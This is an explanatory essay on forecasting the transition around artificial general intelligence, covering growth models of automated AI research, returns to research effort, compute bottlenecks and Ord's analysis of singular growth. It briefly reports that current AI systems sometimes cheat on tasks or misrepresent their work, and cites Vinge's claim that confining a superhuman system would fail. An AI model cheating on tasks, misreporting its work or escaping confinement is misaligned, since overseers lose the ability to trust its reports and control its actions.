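# Is the period around artificial general intelligence a blind spot? Forecasting the transition and the unknowns of self-improving systems

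## What does it mean to call the period around AGI a blind spot?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a common feeling that AGI means roughly human performance on most measurable abilities. He notes that the researcher François Chollet disagrees and defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new abilities, rather than a stock of abilities already learned.

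An AI system that could do nearly all cognitive work could also do AI research, and the better AI that resulted could continue that research. The transition is the period from the automation of most AI research to systems well beyond the best human experts. Some researchers think this is the least understood part of the future, and that more may depend on it than on any other part. The term "blind spot" fits this concern but is imprecise. It may mean that nobody can predict the period, that outsiders cannot observe it, that existing theory does not apply to it, or just that too few people are thinking about it.

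### Good's argument and Vinge's wall

The idea behind the worry is about sixty years old. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. I. J. Good was a British statistician, and his argument for what would happen next takes only a few lines. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
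2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Ord points out that Good's argument relies on step 4, which Good left unstated. In this step, one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

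The early steps are hard to dispute because they nearly follow from the definition. The move from step 4 to step 5, which Good thought unquestionable, is the problem, because the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement is, how long it takes, or whether the next one is harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection precise: the explosion does not follow if good ideas become scarcer fast enough, or if part of the process becomes a bottleneck. Good gives a reason to expect a loop, but whether it accelerates is an empirical question.

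The claim that nobody can see past this point comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length from Good's passage, including Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it and his forecast that it would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Vinge then argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. A machine that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and animals, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had already run into what he called "an opaque wall across the future". He expected the event to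 come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

An analogy with animals and the difficulties of novelists are weak evidence for a wall. Vinge also made predictions about what lies beyond it. In the same paper, he predicts that competition would defeat any ban, that physical confinement of a superhuman system would fail, and that progress would become much faster. A more careful reading is that some things about the period are foreseeable and others are not, much as a weak chess player can foresee losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. Good was modest in this narrower sense. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

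### From one program to a whole company

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones, with or without human involvement. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term in the 2000s. For years, people usually pictured a single program that rewrites its own source code, becomes better at rewriting it, and repeats this until it is far more capable than its makers.

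Today, the loop runs through companies. Researchers choose problems, AI agents write code and run experiments, and automated graders check some of the results. After months of work and a very expensive training run, the company has a new model, which helps build the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly concludes that recursive improvement requires the gains from one cycle to add to the capacity for further gains, but does not require any AI to rewrite itself. More AI participation does not by itself show that gains are building on each other in this way. A company could have AI write all of its code and still see its models improve no faster, because something other than programming was limiting progress.

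A lone program that improves itself might surprise everybody overnight. The period around AGI may be less of a blind spot if self-improvement instead depends on a company's staff, budgets, data centres and long training runs, because these leave evidence, although the company holds most of it.

It also explains why people contradict each other about whether recursive self-improvement has started. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI progress, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for full autonomy. In the first sense, it is plainly under way. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy,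 and adds that AI is not there yet.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and experiment on them. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, and it rises as software improves. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the horizon, as measured by METR, at first doubled roughly every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

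The time horizon is easy to overinterpret. Ord observes that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the benchmark. Such a system could still lack, for example, creativity or the ability to keep learning.

### Three thresholds

Much confusion about the transition comes from running together three events.

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems do all of the research. This may lag behind what AI could do because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, regulation or slow adoption might keep people employed in research that machines could do equally well at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Singular growth is Ord's term for growth that would reach infinity at a finite date in a mathematical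 model.

Full automation of research does not imply self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithmic efficiency doubles in six months, so the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy ideas have gone, and each doubling takes three times as much research work as the one before. With twice as many researchers, the next doubling takes one and a half times as long, or nine months. The two after that take thirteen and a half months and about twenty months, so progress slows even though no human does any of the research.

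If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times the work of the last, successive doublings take six months, four and a half, a little under three and a half, and so on. Economists use a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r, to compare the gain from more research labour with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In a fully automated loop, progress accelerates while r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

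The accelerating company also illustrates singular growth. Its infinite series of doubling times adds up to 24 months, so efficiency in the model reaches infinity after two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen; the model must stop fitting the real process before then. He also shows that if every round of improvement takes some minimum time, however short, growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. So self-sustaining acceleration does not imply singular growth. It can also begin before full automation, since its definition requires only that human labour stay constant.

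"Intelligence explosion" is an awkward term because it is used for more than one of these thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for singular growth. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which is closer to what most people mean and involves no infinities.

On the public evidence, AI in late 2026 has crossed none of the three thresholds, though it has gone a good part of the way to full automation. AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and the best ones complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, as Chan and colleagues report. AI also has many achievements outside AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow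 up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But systems of the same generation sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve. According to Anthropic, the remaining human advantage is judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, but that it appeared to be getting stronger.

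### Four complaints

Calling the period around AGI a blind spot could mean that it is unpredictable, unobserved, untheorised or neglected, and evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others. For example, nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon a month from now, even though satellites monitor the atmosphere constantly, physicists know the equations, and governments fund the work.

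Vinge's complaint was about prediction, and the best modern argument for it is that errors compound. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, and they stress how uncertain that is. If the true rate could be anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold, the high and low forecasts differ by a factor of about a million after ten years. They conclude that a mean or median forecast may be of little use to someone making decisions. The complaint would be stronger if competent forecasters disagreed widely and kept disagreeing as data came in. It would be weaker if forecasts about the run-up had a record of beating simple extrapolation, or if conclusions about the transition held across the whole plausible range of inputs. Missed dates are weak evidence for the complaint. Good's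 deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which is some evidence about how well people forecast arrival times but almost none about whether they can foresee the aftermath.

Whether outsiders can observe the transition depends on who holds the data. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that research could be substantially automated with no external visibility. This concern would prove justified if a company went through a large speed-up months before anyone outside noticed. It would be much weaker if public indicators proved to track internal ones, or if independent auditors had regular access. Companies can help by publishing what they know. In July 2026, METR's researchers credited them with releasing a lot of useful data over six months, and listed more that they could release. But publishing more data may only partly solve the problem.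 Chan and colleagues admit that it is tricky to say precisely what measurement would mark an intelligence explosion, and if Vinge was right, even the people with the best view might miss the start.

The complaint about theory is that existing models and theorems assume away what makes the period unusual. Ord gives the example of recent economic models of self-improvement, in which the central variable often stands for computational efficiency. Such models describe a growing number of AI researchers of fixed ability, a "labour explosion". He considers the lack of models of an actual intelligence explosion an important gap. Genewein and colleagues regard Universal AI, a mathematical ideal of a maximally intelligent agent, as theoretically well understood, but treat the route towards it as uncertain. To answer the complaint, a theory would have to apply to systems that change themselves or build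 cleverer successors, and its predictions would have to hold up in experiments with such systems. Proofs that the standard results no longer hold once a system can modify itself would strengthen the complaint.

Finally, neglect can be measured by how many people work on the problem, how much money they have, and what governments have done. Judged by attention alone, the charge of neglect is harder to defend than it once was. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) made the case for early work on a period in which AI might drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic in writing the paper by Chan and colleagues. They nonetheless conclude that society is insufficiently prepared relative to the stakes. Some of the attention also comes from people trying to bring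 the transition about, and their spending is poor evidence that anyone is trying to understand it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes laboratories and investors organising around the prospect that the self-improvement loop is starting to close. One start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI.

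## Why is the pace of automated AI research hard to forecast?

Whether a fully automated research loop speeds up or slows down depends on r, the returns to research effort. Economists derive r from a simple, standard growth model, but the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured well, and the model may no longer fit once machines do the research.

### The growth model

Let A stand for software quality, which usually means algorithmic efficiency. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure it by comparing years. If the models of 2025 need a third as much compute as those of 2024 to perform equally well, A has tripled. Let E stand for research labour. Then software quality grows as

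dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before, so if β is 1, each doubling takes twice as long. The company imagined earlier, where each doubling took three times as much research as the one before, had a β of about 1.6.

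As long as people do the research, E is set outside the equation, by how many researchers a company hires. Under full automation, E depends on A. Suppose all progress goes into inference efficiency, which means running a system of a given ability on less compute. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so E is proportional to A. If progress goes into training efficiency instead, the company gets better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues keep E proportional to A in this case too, but only by assuming that a gain in ability is worth a proportional gain in numbers, which they admit is questionable.

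Putting E = kA into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

where k and c are constants. The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. In this model r is the ratio λ/β, which is why its threshold is 1.

### Seventeen months or eight years

In a worked example, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings. They round up to nine and get a total of about 17 months, after which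 a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If r is instead 0.727, the low end of Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision, and β stays at 1.01, the same formula implies that each doubling takes about 1.21 times as long as the last. The same nine doublings then take about eight years. This calculation does not appear in Chan and colleagues' paper, but it changes only the value of r in theirs.

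| | r = 1.39 | r = 0.727 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Sixth doubling | 1.1 months | 11.7 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 20.8 months |
| All nine | about 17 months | about 98 months |

In both cases, AI systems do all the research from the first day, and progress starts at the same speed. Current data are consistent with either case.

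The 17-month figure also depends on a λ of 1.40, which implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio r is more reliable than the two exponents that make it up. However, r only determines whether progress accelerates, and the speed also depends on the exponents. With r still at 1.39 and λ cut to 1, the same formula gives about 23 months for a tenfold speed-up.

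### Where the estimates of r come from

In the model, when people do the research and everything grows steadily, the growth rate of software quality (A) equals r times the growth rate of research effort (E). So one can estimate r by dividing the first rate by the second, though neither is easy to measure.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, measured research effort by counting published papers and used existing estimates of how fast each field's algorithms had improved. Their 90% credible intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. All three central estimates are above 1. The highest is 1.89 for language models, the only field whose entire interval is above 1.

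A count of papers poorly measures research effort. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. A count of language papers therefore misses some of the effort behind the transformer, but also counting every vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work. The measure of output is crude too, because Ho and Whitfill had one average growth rate for each field rather than yearly figures, and had to assume that progress had been steady.

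Their second method used OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous annual rate of about 0.85, compute spending at about 1.3 and the efficiency of language models at about 1.1. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for the rest, those figures give an r of about 0.96. This puts language models just below the threshold, whereas the first method put them well above it.

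The errors don't all bias estimates of r in the same direction. Academic research feeds into company research but has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those would probably raise r too. But compute grew very fast over the years the data cover, so some of the apparent improvement in software may have come from having more chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

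These estimates also use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. To address this, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen, and compares this with the growth of AI companies' staff. The resulting estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Although this measure is closer to the right quantity, the central estimate is barely above the threshold and the interval is still very wide.

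Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than learning everything else in the model would. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could presumably narrow the range a good deal with data they already have.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. The equation above leaves out the second need. A million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might compensate by designing better experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

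Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, labour can make up for scarce compute. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and scarce compute eventually holds research back however much labour there is. When σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without a matching increase in compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and labour are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. The first analysis used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

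In the second analysis, they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Chips had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so fast that each of these experiments had become more expensive. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and frontier-scale experiments look like almost perfect complements.

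Which analysis is right matters a great deal. If σ is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as more are found. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Their data cannot settle the question because they had no yearly figures for research compute. Instead, they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second analysis, as they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and experiments took the other 90%.

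In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but its effect is proportional to labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which cuts each of their estimates of r by a factor of three. All of them then fall below 1, which counts against an explosion.

The best reply is that experiments may not have to grow as the largest models do. Researchers already use small models to predict how large ones will behave, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve those predictions. Better software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. But that gain disappears if the company uses the same software to train a bigger frontier model and then has to test its ideas at the new scale.

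A compute bottleneck may also take effect too late to be reassuring. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a common version of the economists' formula in which σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Suppose a company got that full boost at once, with β near 1, so that each doubling of A halved the growth rate. On the growth model above, A would double about five times in under five months before the boost wore off, which is nearly two years of progress at today's pace. The acceleration would not sustain itself, but that might make little difference to people living through it.

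### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute might also limit progress because some ideas help only when there is a lot of it. An earlier study by Epoch AI researchers and others estimated that the algorithms used to train language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which innovations were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular ones and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

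Gundlach and colleagues then trained models at a range of sizes and found most of the missing improvement. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with compute. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch gave an improvement of about 350 times. A better rule for dividing compute between bigger models and more training data gave a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement that the team could reconstruct.

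This makes the past rate of software progress hard to use in a forecast. Take a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two when compared with an ordinary transformer. Both measurements are correct, but only the first would lead anyone to expect further progress. If companies stopped adding chips, much of the improvement that researchers credit to algorithms might stop too. Small experiments could also miss the next invention of this kind, because it might look unremarkable until someone tried it at scale.

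Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently. Companies knew that their compute was growing, so they had far more reason to look for algorithms that suit large scale than for ones that do well on a fixed budget. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for the latter and might find them, although we can't tell from the historical record how many exist. The experiments also used very small models, the largest transformer having about 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation.

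### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Better data may also account for much of what is called algorithmic progress. Some of those gains can happen only once, because a developer who has filtered the junk out of a set of web pages cannot filter it out again. Ho and Whitfill say they could become less confident in an explosion if most software improvement turned out to come from data.

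But AI systems can make their own training data. In mathematics and programming, models attempt problems, check whether they succeeded and learn from the results. They can also filter existing data and help to build new training environments. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI agent can change a training program and quickly see whether it runs better. It suits biology much less, because feedback often has to come from slow, expensive experiments. A shortage of data may therefore have more effect on which abilities accelerate than on whether any do.

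Tasks that resist automation are a more general obstacle. If AI makes nine-tenths of a project instantaneous and people still have to do the remaining tenth, the project gets at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a temporary burst of growth. Suppose training a model needs two processes and AI can improve only one. As that process gets cheaper, the other makes up more of the total cost, until further improvements to the first hardly matter. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can get at most twice as fast.

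Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply by considering hardware as well as software. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, sufficiently fast automation of research in both could in principle produce an explosion even though some tasks resist automation. Cunningham and colleagues set out the general condition using a matrix that records, for every pair of inputs such as algorithms, data and chips, how much a 1% increase in one speeds up the accumulation of the other. Growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly all the feedback loops together amplify an increase, is above 1. Several loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration may sustain it together. However, the loops that run through chip factories and data centres take years, so an explosion that needed them would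 come more slowly than the 17-month calculation suggests.

Tadepalli applies the same idea to software alone. In this model, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. The compute it needs for tasks it has already taken over also has to fall quickly enough, because the company is spreading a fixed stock of chips over more and more work. Tadepalli estimates the spread of automation from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining work.

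On those figures, automation is probably fast enough, and efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49% of the simulations ended in an explosion. Efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37%, and a lack of automation alone did so in only 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The assumption about task length also looks generous. Deciding which research direction to drop may take a good researcher ten minutes, but it may be automated later than a week-long programming job.

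Long training runs also limit the pace because developers have to wait for them, and Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, software quality already doubles in less than three months by the third doubling. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so developers could keep shortening them. They could also improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one from scratch. Both points are reasonable, but a company can use a gain in training efficiency only once, either to train an equally good model in less time or to train a better model in the same time. The growth model counts the gain in full and leaves out this tradeoff. It is still an open question how short the generation time (the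 time for one trip round the loop) can become.

### Why past trends may not carry over

Software efficiency has improved at a fairly steady rate for years, but companies sustained that rate by rapidly increasing staff and compute. In the growth model, progress slows if the number of researchers stays constant. Extending the past trend therefore assumes that these inputs will keep growing as they did, and automation would change how they grow. Research labour could grow much faster than any company can hire, while the stock of chips could grow more slowly than it has.

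The inputs have already started to change. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Earlier estimates of r cover a period when AI did very little research. Dividing one growth rate by another also gives the right value for r only while growth is steady, and an intelligence explosion would end steady growth.

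The model itself may not hold once AI automates research. Charles Jones, an economist, devised it in the 1990s for whole economies, where the number of researchers and the level of productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Automation could increase research labour far more abruptly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, if systems as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's systems do. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. With λ at 1.40, the model implies that a thousandfold increase in research labour would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster. That is implausible, because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come before others. Philip Trammell, an economist, has proposed a version of the model in which the current level of software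 limits how much extra labour can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to fit to data.

The model also assumes that a better researcher is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under this assumption, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better research than he does. That is probably wrong, and if so, smarter AI researchers could speed up progress by more than any estimate of r implies. But intelligence may be harder to increase than efficiency, in which case the estimates are too high. r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually reach physical limits, though nobody knows how far away they are.

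Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments instead. A company could randomly assign different amounts of compute to research teams and compare what they discover, or test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The most informative experiments would need enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

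## Can early measurements show whether growth will explode?

Even if AI companies ran those experiments and measured r exactly, they still could not be sure whether growth would explode, according to Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University. A measurement of r describes the loop at ability levels it has already reached, but an explosion depends on how the loop behaves at every higher level.

"Explode" here means singular growth. Ord studies it because it is the most extreme kind of growth a feedback loop can produce, and because he thinks the usual economic models make it seem easier to reach than it is.

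### Growth without steps

Ord starts with the equation

dA/dt = f(A)

where A is some measure of an AI system's ability and f(A) is the speed at which it improves when it has reached level A. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time it takes to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) stays above zero the whole way up.

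Three choices of f show the possibilities. In each case, let A start at 2 and measure time in years.

| Time to reach | f(A) = A | f(A) = A·log A | f(A) = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 13.1 years | 3.0 years | just under 6 months |
| A trillion | 26.9 years | 3.7 years | just under 6 months |
| Infinity | never | never | 6 months |

The first column shows ordinary exponential growth, and the last shows singular growth, in which A becomes infinite at a finite date. In the middle column, the growth rate keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A stays finite at every date, because squaring the target always adds about eight months to the time A takes to reach it.

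The economists' models have no middle column, because in them any growth faster than exponential is singular. They make f a power of A, and in the growth model described earlier the exponent is 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when the exponent is above 1, which happens exactly when r is above 1. In the 17-month calculation, for example, the doublings would reach infinity after about 19 months.

Ord shows that this comes from choosing a power of A, and that other functions behave differently. He suggests that A·log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of A, because they learned a little from each other. But he concedes that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow here. A real process could easily end up outside it if ideas got harder to find.

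### Generation time

The gap becomes much wider once growth in the model happens in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them. These steps are too short to notice, and a smooth curve describes the noise well enough. In AI development, each step lasts one generation time, which may be months, because someone has to find a better method, train a system with it and put that system to work on the next one.

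Let Tₙ be the time the nth trip round the loop takes and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- The generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite number.
- The improvements, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, add up to infinity.

Each trip adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot become infinite in a finite number of trips. For A to become infinite by some date, infinitely many trips must finish before then, which is possible only if their times have a finite sum. The improvements must also have an infinite sum, because if they added up to ten, A would rise by only ten. If both conditions hold, all the trips finish by a certain date, and by then A has passed every finite level.

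Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth trip, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the trip times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, have no finite sum, so this growth is not singular.

In the second case, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, slightly less than 1/n, and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 years and the improvements add up to infinity, so the growth is singular. After 50 years, A has risen by about 69, so the singular process would be the easier of the two to live through over that period.

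### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The idea of ever-shorter steps dates back to at least 1985, when Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve every two once artificial computer scientists had doubled the size of the research community. In his equations, any constant level of spending makes that community infinitely large in a finite time. This takes 4.6 years if each year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, and 21.5 years with a hundredth of that money. Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he still thought a hundredfold expansion very likely.

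In Ord's simpler version, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and faster computers make the AI systems think faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory cannot change over to a new chip any faster.

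| Doubling | Finished, no floor | Finished, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 3 years | 3 years |
| Third | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Fourth | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| Fifth | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| Sixth | 3.94 years | 4.25 years |
| All of them | 4 years | never |

With the floor, computer speed doubles only five times by year four, a 32-fold gain. After that, it grows 16-fold every year, which is extremely fast but still exponential.

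Ord thinks some floor is very likely. The loops that could improve AI range in length from decades, for designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, to seconds, for rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so an agent that keeps rewriting its own tools will probably run out of useful changes unless the model improves too.

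The need to train new models is the obvious candidate for a floor. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the pace of progress would double after about six doublings of software efficiency rather than five, because a company would have to use one of them to shorten training runs. If training runs still take 100 days when full automation arrives, progress reaches infinity after about 16 months instead of five. The note concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not block it. However, both estimates assume that training can get faster without limit, and by Ord's theorem singular growth is impossible without that assumption. The note adds that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot split a training run across enough chips.

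### What a finite record can settle

The two columns of the last table are identical for the first three years and nine months. During that time, someone with perfect measurements of both processes could not tell which one was about to reach infinity.

In general, observers can neither confirm singular growth nor rule it out without an assumption about how the curve continues beyond what they have measured. As long as growth does not stop, the climb from today's level to any higher finite level takes a finite time. Whether the whole climb takes a finite time therefore depends only on what happens above that level, however high that level is. The same holds for the two sums in the theorem, since changing the first million terms cannot make an infinite sum finite.

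Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure reaches about 310 times its starting level after a year and about 80 million times after two, but it never becomes infinite. A reader of the economic literature might still mistake this for singular growth, because it is faster than exponential. The same three figures could also begin a curve that reaches infinity in month six, or one that goes flat in month five.

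No finite set of observations settles what any curve does at infinity, so this result is less specific to AI than it first sounds. The difficulty doesn't appear in the economists' model because f is assumed to be a power of A. A single number then fixes the whole curve, and one good measurement of that number at today's level would be enough. Much of the debate about r proceeds as if this were the case. Ord still counts an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how r is changing and how far the generation time could fall. Near the threshold, though, tiny differences lead to entirely different outcomes, and the available measurements are rough.

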